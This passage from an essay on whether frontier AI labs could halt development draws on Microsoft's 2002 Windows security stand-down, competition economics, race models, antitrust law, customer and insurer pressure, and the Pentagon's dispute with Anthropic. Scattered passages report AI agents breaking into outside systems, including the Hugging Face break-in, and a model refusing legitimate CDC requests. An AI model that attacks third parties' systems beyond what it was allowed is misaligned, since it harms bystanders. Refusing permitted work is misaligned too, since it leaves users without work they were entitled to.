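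A halt would hurt OpenAI sooner because the company needs investors now. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI was still trying to close a reduced funding round of $20 billion and had given investors more time to decide. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive. It has also told investors to expect revenue to triple in 2027, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If a halt cost it a tenth of that increase, it would lose $7 billion, seventy times what Gates said Microsoft's halt had cost, and would have to explain the shortfall to prospective investors.

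Google is the lab most like Microsoft in 2002. Advertising brings in most of its revenue, it trains and runs Gemini on its own chips, and it can put the model into products people already use. If money were the only obstacle, Google would be the natural company to halt first.

### Two months behind

A lab that halts, then, is hurt mainly by what its rivals do in the meantime. One way to estimate that harm is to look at how fast the price of AI is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks (standard tests) covering mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $1 at the start of a two-month halt would cost about 65 cents at the end, since two months is a sixth of a year and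 the sixth root of 13 is about 1.53.

Suppose two labs each charge $1 for a task that costs them 85 cents, which gives them roughly Anthropic's adjusted operating margin. One lab halts, and its costs stay the same. The other keeps cutting its costs in line with the trend and can soon charge 65 cents at the same margin. The first lab must then either match that price and lose 20 cents on every task, or keep its price and lose customers.

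The average hides a pattern that is worse for a lab at the front. When some model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. Applying their rates to halts of different lengths gives the following falls in cost:

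| Length of halt | Performance level just reached | Average | Level reached two years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Two months | 51% | 35% | 23% |
| Six months | 88% | 72% | 54% |

OpenAI's two-week pause is in the top row, where the damage is small. A two-month stand-down like Microsoft's would use up much of the time in which a lab can charge a premium for a new model. Anthropic has sold at least four versions of its Opus model in 2026, so two months is most of the gap between versions.

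These figures probably overstate the cost of a halt for older capabilities. A halted lab's engineers could still make its existing models cheaper to run. The trend also follows the cheapest model on the market at each moment, and no single rival always matches that price. Some of the fall in prices may come from subsidy, as a reader, Nils Lehr, pointed out in a comment on the article. OpenAI currently spends about $2.35 for every dollar it takes in, and prices could rise again if investors stop covering such losses. Roodman and Bye themselves warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

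Anthropic's pause on most new features in the spring gives some more direct evidence. Revenue grew by 144% that quarter. Customers were paying for existing models and don't seem to have minded waiting for new features. Growth fell to 47% in the following quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the models, because users disliked several versions of Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data and a possible summer lull. Each ten percentage points of growth in that quarter were worth about $1.2 billion in revenue, so a period with slightly worse models can cost more than a long pause in features.

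The Windows halt is therefore a misleading guide to what a lab could safely halt. Microsoft could freeze Windows because its customers were staying anyway. A lab can freeze its apps for a few months with similarly little risk, and one has done so. But customers choose between labs by comparing their models, so a lab that stops improving its model risks losing them.

How much a lab would permanently lose is less clear. In the markets Anderson describes, a company that arrives late may never get in. But switching costs in AI are low, so customers who leave a lab can easily return. OpenAI fell behind Anthropic among Ramp's customers in May and was recovering by August. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, says no company's lead is permanent. If so, a halt would cost a lab some revenue for as long as it was behind, and a company with Anthropic's savings could absorb that loss.

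Staying behind would be expensive, though. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally trail the best closed ones. They handle 19% of the text that US businesses process with AI, but 岳 reports that they receive 4% of the spending. Some of that gap exists because any hosting company can offer an open model and undercut the others, so the gap exaggerates how much a lab would lose by being late. It still suggests that a lab with the second-best model could keep a lot of its traffic and lose most of its income.

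A lead might still become permanent. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI models do the research that produces better models, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If better models speed up research, a lab two months behind today could be further behind next year, and a halt would do more damage the later it came. Companies have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, so the claim is weak evidence about how AI research will develop. It is better evidence of what Anthropic's managers would be thinking about if somebody proposed a halt.

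### Whether a monopoly would be safer

Microsoft's history gives a good reason to doubt that AI would be safer with one dominant lab, even if a monopolist can stop more easily than a competitor can. In 2003 Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's monopoly was itself a threat to security. Nearly every computer ran the same software, so one flaw exposed nearly all of them at once. They also argued that Microsoft had tied its products tightly together to keep customers from leaving, and that this made the software more complex and therefore harder to secure. The trade association that published the paper had long opposed Microsoft, but the worms had already demonstrated the first point.

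So Microsoft's monopoly paid for the halt and also helped create the need for it. A dominant AI lab could be in the same position. It would have the money and time to stop, but a bad tendency in its model would appear in almost every business that used AI, and those businesses would have no other supplier to switch to. Competition between labs may protect businesses less than Geer's argument suggests, because models from different labs can share a fault. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar attacks from several companies' models in their simulations.

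A lab could also get some of Microsoft's freedom to stop if its rivals stopped at the same time. Anthropic prefers this route. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and that most of its proposals would have to apply across the industry.

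## Whether competing labs could halt together

Gates could stop work on Windows without anyone else's consent. If a lab that halts loses mainly by falling behind the others, stopping at the same time would remove most of that loss, but competitors would have to arrange it. They would need to agree on what event or test result starts the halt, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. A lab that broke the agreement would also have to lose more than it gained.

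### Why both labs race

The numbers in this example are invented. Labs A and B each decide whether to halt for eight weeks. Each payoff combines a lab's profit with the harm it expects from an accident, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

Both labs would rather halt together and get 8 each than race and get 5 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 10 instead of 8 if B halts and 5 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the labs.

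Promising to halt does not help, because each lab still gains by breaking its promise. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating lab with probability p and the penalty is 5. Cheating on a halted rival is then worth 10 − 5p on average, which is less than the 8 from halting too if p is above 40%. But a lab that expects its rival to race will still race unless p is above 60%. Between 40% and 60%, the labs will halt only if they trust each other to. A trigger announced in advance would help in that range, because each lab would know when to expect the other to stop.

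Checks could deter cheating without any penalty if they were fast enough. If the payoffs build up evenly over the eight weeks, and A resumes work as soon as it catches B cheating, then B earns 10t + 5(1 − t), where t is the fraction of the halt during which B cheats undetected. That is more than 8 only if t is above 0.6, or about five weeks. Five weeks may not be long enough to catch a careful cheater. OpenAI took eight weeks from first seeing its own agents on the internet to block the test.

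The result also depends on how dangerous the labs think racing is. A lab that sees little danger may not want even a joint halt, while one that fears what it might build may value racing alone at less than 8, in which case it would halt if it were confident that its rival would too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems close to the second position. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as writing that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes".

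### More labs, and labs that know more

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between any number of teams and assumes that only the first to build a very powerful AI matters. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team scores 0. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

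If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose a safety level of s = m/(n × e), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Safety falls as teams are added because cutting it hurts a team only if that team wins, and each team is then less likely to win. If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is limited by its lead and equals that lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1.

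With m and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every capability | 67% | 83% |

In the model of the race, adding teams usually increases the danger, and so does giving teams more information about how capable their rivals are. Verifying a halt need not add to that danger, because an inspector could confirm that a lab had stopped training without revealing how good its unreleased model was. Rivals can already judge released models, since labs publish test scores and anyone can buy access.

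The model probably overstates the pressure on today's labs. It has a single race with one winner, and the teams cannot make agreements or change course. OpenAI and Anthropic have already overtaken each other among business customers and may do so again. The model would fit much better if AI began to automate AI research and a small lead became permanent.

### What the labs have asked for

Employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to halt or slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause"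 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted on GitHub, counted 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signers included Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz notes that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI lab, was absent. He also quotes an estimate that the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. These small minorities include many of the people who run the research.

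OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Endorsing it required little of them because it calls for governments to act. Each lab can also use the statement's phrase "intense competitive pressure" to explain why it doesn't slow down alone.

In September, Amodei asked for more. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs must improve their models more slowly, and he proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all backed the essay within nine hours,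 according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, which fits Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. It is choosing to wait for the rest of the industry on the other steps, as company law does not seem to require this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Its conditions have changed little since June, when it suggested that a slowdown might help if its peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

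None of this is a proposal for a stand-down like Microsoft's. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He prefers legal speed limits, which might be harder to check than a halt. An evaluator inside a lab can see whether a large training run is going on, but can't say whether the lab is improving its models too fast until everyone agrees on how to measure improvement.

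The labs don't have a shared trigger for halting either. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to pausing development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. A company that decides whether its own trigger has been met has an obvious reason to interpret it narrowly. Amodei's simpler suggestion is that every frontier lab should act as if the break-in had happened to it. Anthropic came fairly close to doing this with its own training pause over the summer.

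Bill Gates wrote in an August essay that he would probably support a credible plan for a global slowdown but did not expect to see one, because geopolitical and economic incentives "are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*. He would still like an international body that borrows from nuclear inspections and aviation regulation, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*. The four executives' endorsements came a few weeks later and are some evidence against his prediction. But Amodei was still outlining possible rules in November, so Gates may well be right.

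### Agreements between competitors

US antitrust law might prevent labs from halting together even if they all wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between rivals to limit output, and a joint halt on new models could look like one.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. AI labs would be delaying technology that might endanger the public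 rather than protect it, but they would still be rivals agreeing not to out-develop each other.

By 20 September, soon after that month's endorsements, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had filed a proposed class action, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that they accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and a few approving posts about an essay are weak evidence of one. American competition specialists had the same worry about a collective slowdown, according to Loupia's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (2026).

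Antitrust law allows companies to lobby the government together, so *Pacing the Frontier* itself probably does not violate it. The law also allows a lab to halt by its own decision, even if its rivals then decide to do the same. Amodei accepts that the labs would need government support for an explicit agreement. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse".

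In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company is leading the race. A freeze that keeps every lab in its place would benefit the leader. Amodei may still be sincere, but this is a good reason for someone other than the labs to set the terms. The law provides another reason, since a court would not enforce a penalty in an illegal agreement. The penalty would have to come from a government, or from rivals resuming development.

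### China and open-weight models

An agreement among American labs would leave out the Chinese ones. Axios quoted Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei makes a weaker version of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries.

That limit may be too tight for his own plan. He writes that an extra year or two to work on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. If the American lead is shorter than a year, the labs cannot gain that much time without China's agreement. A two-month halt would be much easier to fit within that lead.

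Bessent also assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, but it may. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. If Chinese labs get much of their progress this way, they would have less to learn from once American models stopped improving, and the American lead would shrink more slowly than Bessent fears. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could be used to report a trigger, but it would not show that anyone had stopped.

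Once a developer has published a model's weights, no agreement between labs can stop other people from training it further. Still, very few organisations have enough chips to push the frontier forward, so a halt could work without covering everyone who downloads a model. The bigger threat would be to the halted labs' revenue, because open-weight models would keep getting cheaper and better while the labs stood still. Restricting open models would be politically difficult. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged Washington not to ban them, as SiliconANGLE reported, and Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

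### Stopping alone

A lab may not need to wait for the others. Mowshowitz argues that moving people and computing power into safety work would be "selfishly good for the individual labs", which he thinks spend far too little on it. He expects that more companies would then adopt AI and sales would rise, even if models improved a little more slowly. After the Hugging Face break-in, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models.

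The invented numbers above show how this could be true. If B keeps racing, A loses 3 units by halting for eight weeks, the difference between 5 and 2. It would lose about 0.75 units by halting for two weeks. A should therefore halt alone for two weeks if finding and fixing faults in that time is worth more to it than the 0.75 units. OpenAI's managers apparently made a similar judgement about their two-week training pause.

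David Sacks, a former Trump official, has also pressed the labs to act alone, though he did so to question their sincerity. Berkowitz reports that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks had spent the same day promoting the argument that a slowdown would help America's adversaries, so he almost certainly thought it would have significant drawbacks.

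John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A lab could begin with a short halt of its own and let outside evaluators confirm it, which would give its rivals some evidence that a halt can be checked. Its lawyers would probably want it to attribute the halt entirely to faults in its own models and say nothing about what its rivals should do.

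## Pressure from large customers, including governments as buyers

Pressure from customers might get a lab to halt even when competition with its rivals would otherwise keep it from doing so. For that to happen, the lab's failings must hurt its customers, or they have no reason to complain. The customers must be able to leave, or at least to withhold some money. They must also be able to describe what they want precisely enough to check that they got it, or they may pay for a promise they can't verify.

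Microsoft's customers were certainly suffering in 2001. Whether they could leave depended on what they had bought.

### Microsoft's customers, 2001 to 2004

Companies that ran Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), had alternatives. Bekker, in *Gartner*, quotes John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advising companies hit by both worms to "immediately investigate alternatives to IIS", including Apache. He argued mainly that IIS was expensive to own because fixes arrived almost weekly and took work to install. He expected attacks to continue until Microsoft released a completely rewritten and publicly tested version, which he didn't think would happen before the end of 2002.

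Gartner seldom steered clients away from a particular product, according to eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*. Microsoft's spokesman called the advice extreme and pointed out that Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed every fix. That didn't address Pescatore's complaint that many customers couldn't keep up with the fixes.

In the summer of 2001, before Code Red, the insurer J.S. Wurzler Underwriting Managers began charging clients that used IIS up to 15% more. Its surveys of more than 400 companies had found that administrators of Windows systems tended to have less training and to change jobs more often than those running open-source systems. Clients could earn a discount by proving they had installed the fixes. eWeek found no other insurer planning to do the same.

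The US Air Force could not leave so easily, because it depended on Microsoft for email and much else. John Gilligan became its chief information officer in November 2001, with an annual technology budget of $6 billion. He met senior Microsoft executives and told them that the Air Force expected more secure software. He then made the warning public in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* (Acohido, 2002). He said the Air Force would take its business to whoever offered better security, and Lipner replied for Microsoft, "Message received."

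That article appeared on 10 March 2002, nearly eight weeks after Gates's memo and more than a month into the Windows halt, so the public warning caused neither. Acohido describes the memo as a reaction to growing criticism from the Air Force and others. But Gilligan had been in his job only a few weeks when Lipner's group planned the halt, so his own complaints probably had little effect on that decision. Gartner's advice came early enough to have had more influence.

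The $6 billion also overstates Gilligan's power, because it paid for all of the Air Force's information technology. His eventual deal with Microsoft was worth roughly $500 million. If that covered six years, it was about $83 million a year, or 0.3% of Microsoft's 2002 revenue. Microsoft could have managed without the money, but the embarrassment of losing the US military as a customer over security would have been much worse. Gilligan told Acohido that he wanted Microsoft to set an example for other suppliers.

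Two days before the article appeared, Gilligan told Congress that poor commercial software was the Air Force's "single biggest vulnerability". At the same session, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Hearings on National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* (2002), Linton Wells, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the industry's new promises about security and said he looked forward to seeing proof. From that summer, the Pentagon would require commercial products in its secure systems to pass an evaluation run by two government agencies. Wells called this a "significantly larger lever" than the department had had before. Passing was still a weak guarantee of security. Windows 2000 passed an evaluation of this kind in October 2002, and the Blaster worm infected it the following August.

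In March 2003, Gilligan was still telling suppliers that the Air Force could not cope with one or more new vulnerabilities a day, according to Government Executive's *Air Force CIO urges software firms to excise vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *How to cut patchwork… and save a cool $100m* reported that the Air Force was by then spending more on patching its systems than on the software itself. Gilligan began negotiating with Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, that summer.

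The resulting 2004 agreement replaced 38 software contracts and nine support contracts with two. It covered about 525,000 computers, which would all use one of three or four standard configurations under a policy of "comply or do not connect". Gilligan told Lopez, in *New agreement will strengthen network security*, that the Air Force had previously had thousands of configurations and could take months to install a patch. Microsoft and the Air Force would test each patch together and send it to every machine automatically. The Air Force expected to save $100 million, but Gilligan said security was the main purpose.

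The Air Force, which had threatened to leave Microsoft, ended up with a larger and more uniform contract. In *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force* (2009), Schneier praised the deal as the use of government buying power he had long wanted. A Microsoft employee corrected him, explaining that the Air Force used the same Windows code as everyone else, with stricter settings. Those settings reached other customers, though, because they grew into a federal standard that anyone could download.

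It makes sense that the Air Force bargained over settings, since it could require unique administrator passwords that expired after 60 days and then check every machine. It had no comparable way to check whether Microsoft's programmers were making fewer mistakes. Gilligan's persistence probably helped keep security on Microsoft's agenda after the worms were out of the news, but nothing suggests the Air Force designed the process that Microsoft's programmers followed.

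### What businesses can demand from a lab

Customers can leave an AI lab more easily than the Air Force could leave Microsoft, and some can leave quickly, as a sudden government ban on Claude in February 2026 showed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records how customers responded. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the day of the ban, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it.

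The Pentagon, however, gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and trade associations told the court that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The difference probably comes from how people use the model. An office can block a chatbot in an afternoon, but a company that has built a product around one model has to test and adjust that product before it can switch to another.

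Businesses seem to use this freedom mainly to get better models, as their reaction to the weaker versions of Opus suggested. OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic among Ramp's customers only weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Those customers may still have cared about the break-in, but Anthropic's models had attacked outside companies too, so switching between the two market leaders would not have avoided this behaviour.

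Contracts can make a lab pay for some harms. The largest developers typically promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output and to cover the damages if the customer loses. Customers had a clear reason to ask for this, and a court can decide whether an infringement has occurred. Standard terms usually offer much less protection against other losses and tend to cap what the developer owes. A promise to pay for damage that an agent does to other people's systems would put far more pressure on a lab, but only a very large customer could get one.

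Certification gives customers limited assurance about how a model behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, for example how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. An auditor can confirm that a lab has these procedures without finding out whether its newest model would break into another company's systems. Federal security certification has a similar limit. In June 2025 Claude received authorisation for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified work, but that process examines the security of the service that runs a model, not how the model behaves.

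The Pentagon goes further. Each time it wants to use a new Claude model, it and its cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations, without Anthropic's supervision. They give the model tasks like those it will be used for, then compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Few businesses have the resources to do the same for every release, and a company that tried a model on its invoices would learn little about how the model behaves when given a hacking task that has no solution. If the government published its results, other buyers could use them, much as they could use the Air Force's settings.

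### Insurers

Insurers have responded to AI more broadly than they did to IIS, but in a less useful way. Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording supplied by ISO, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that has no connection with the international standards body. In January 2026, three optional ISO clauses became available for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes them:

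- one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel) arising from generative AI;
- one removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury;
- one removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from the separate part of a policy that deals with products and completed work.

By April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these clauses or their own versions, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by midyear. The headline refers to policies, but the review counted filing records. Joe Lam, who helped write the clauses at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

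Businesses that lose this cover may struggle to replace it. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement from insurers with ordinary state licenses. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the customer and the insurer may dispute coverage after a loss. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, extends this risk to cyber insurance and professional liability. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported by Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

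Lam defends the clauses by arguing that without them some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. That is reasonable from an insurer's point of view, but the clauses do little to reward a careful lab. Wurzler charged clients more if they used one product and gave a discount to those who maintained it, so a client could save money by switching or by patching. The new clauses apply to generative AI in general, so a business loses the same cover whether it chooses the safest model on the market or the least safe.

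Some insurers may yet charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, as Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, suggested to Jergler. To set different prices for different models, they would need to know which models cause more losses. Wurzler had 400 companies to compare, but an insurer today would have to work mostly from a few incidents and from tests that the labs often run themselves. The models tested may also be out of date within months.

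### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the largest public confrontation between a customer and a lab in 2026, the customer demanded fewer restrictions. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted uses including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

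That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put a similar term into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

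Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to defence. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed on 3 March. One of the two laws Hegseth relied on defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress passed that law out of concern about a globalised technology industry, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions refer to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

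The Pentagon argues that it can't depend on a supplier that might interfere with a lawful operation. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that keeping control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

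Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company also showed that once it has delivered a model to the military, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see how people use it, so the limits on use existed only in the contract.

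The government later stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic had secret access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its worry about refusals is better supported. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A similar refusal during a military operation could be serious. But any lab's model might refuse, and the Pentagon can test models for refusals, so this risk hardly justifies singling out one company.

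Two courts considered the designation, each under a different law, and came to opposite conclusions:

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, on 25 September |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Judging the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility |

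In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. But the law did not allow it to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, or to retaliate against the company for its opinions. She noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation, which he would be unlikely to write to someone he considered a saboteur.

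In Washington, the majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The surviving designation stops contractors from using Claude on defence contracts but, as MeriTalk explained in April, not from using it elsewhere.

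The Pentagon was well placed to put pressure on AI developers as a customer. A failure in battle would hurt it directly, it could test what it bought, and it had other labs to choose from. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of its break with Anthropic. Yet the Pentagon could not make Anthropic give way. The original agreement was worth little more than a day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the main threat was the wider ban. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the ban, helped by the San Francisco court's order in March.

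The Pentagon's threat to leave was not entirely convincing either. By April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist, but *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described an administration that did not fully agree about the company.

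A later government could use the same power to demand more safety. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Katsas worried at the May appeal hearing that "the model is still unpredictable". That is true of every lab's models. If unpredictability helps to justify a designation, the Pentagon could threaten to exclude any lab that fails its safety tests. Anthropic's objection, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. That objection would still apply, because demands for safety could also be foolish.

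### Harm to people who are not customers

The worms of 2001 hurt Microsoft's own customers, so their complaints mostly served the public interest too. The main victims in 2026 were bystanders. A business that was happy with a lab's coding assistant had no commercial reason to stop paying for it when the same lab's research model broke into Hugging Face.

Customers will have more reason to care when an agent working for them does the damage, because the victim can sue them. The new insurance exclusions add to this pressure in some cases, since a business whose insurer won't cover an injury must pay for it or try to recover the cost from the lab. But the victim has to notice the harm and trace it to the right agent, and some of the organisations that Claude broke into did not notice.

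Customers are much more likely to notice when a model refuses a legitimate request, which wastes their time at once, than when it is slightly too willing to attack strangers, which may never affect them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had good reason to complain, and Anthropic was right to help. Still, a lab that listened only to complaints about refusals would tend to loosen its models' restrictions over time, even if no customer wanted the models to be dangerous.

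The dispute with the Pentagon is an extreme case of the same problem. Mass surveillance would affect Americans who had no part in the negotiations, and a mistake by an autonomous weapon could kill civilians abroad. The company selling the model argued to keep restrictions that its customer wanted removed.

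## Pressure from regulators and lawmakers

Governments can help people who do no business with a company. A regulator doesn't have to be a customer to fine the company, make it prove that it has changed, or keep its product off the market. In 2002 the US government used very little of this power to make Microsoft's software more secure, and no law required Microsoft to halt Windows development or adopt the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

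### What the government did about Microsoft

Microsoft did receive one legal order about security that year. It concerned Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one username and password, and Passport Wallet, an add-on that stored their credit card numbers. In July 2001 a coalition of consumer groups complained about Passport to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Microsoft settled the case in August 2002.

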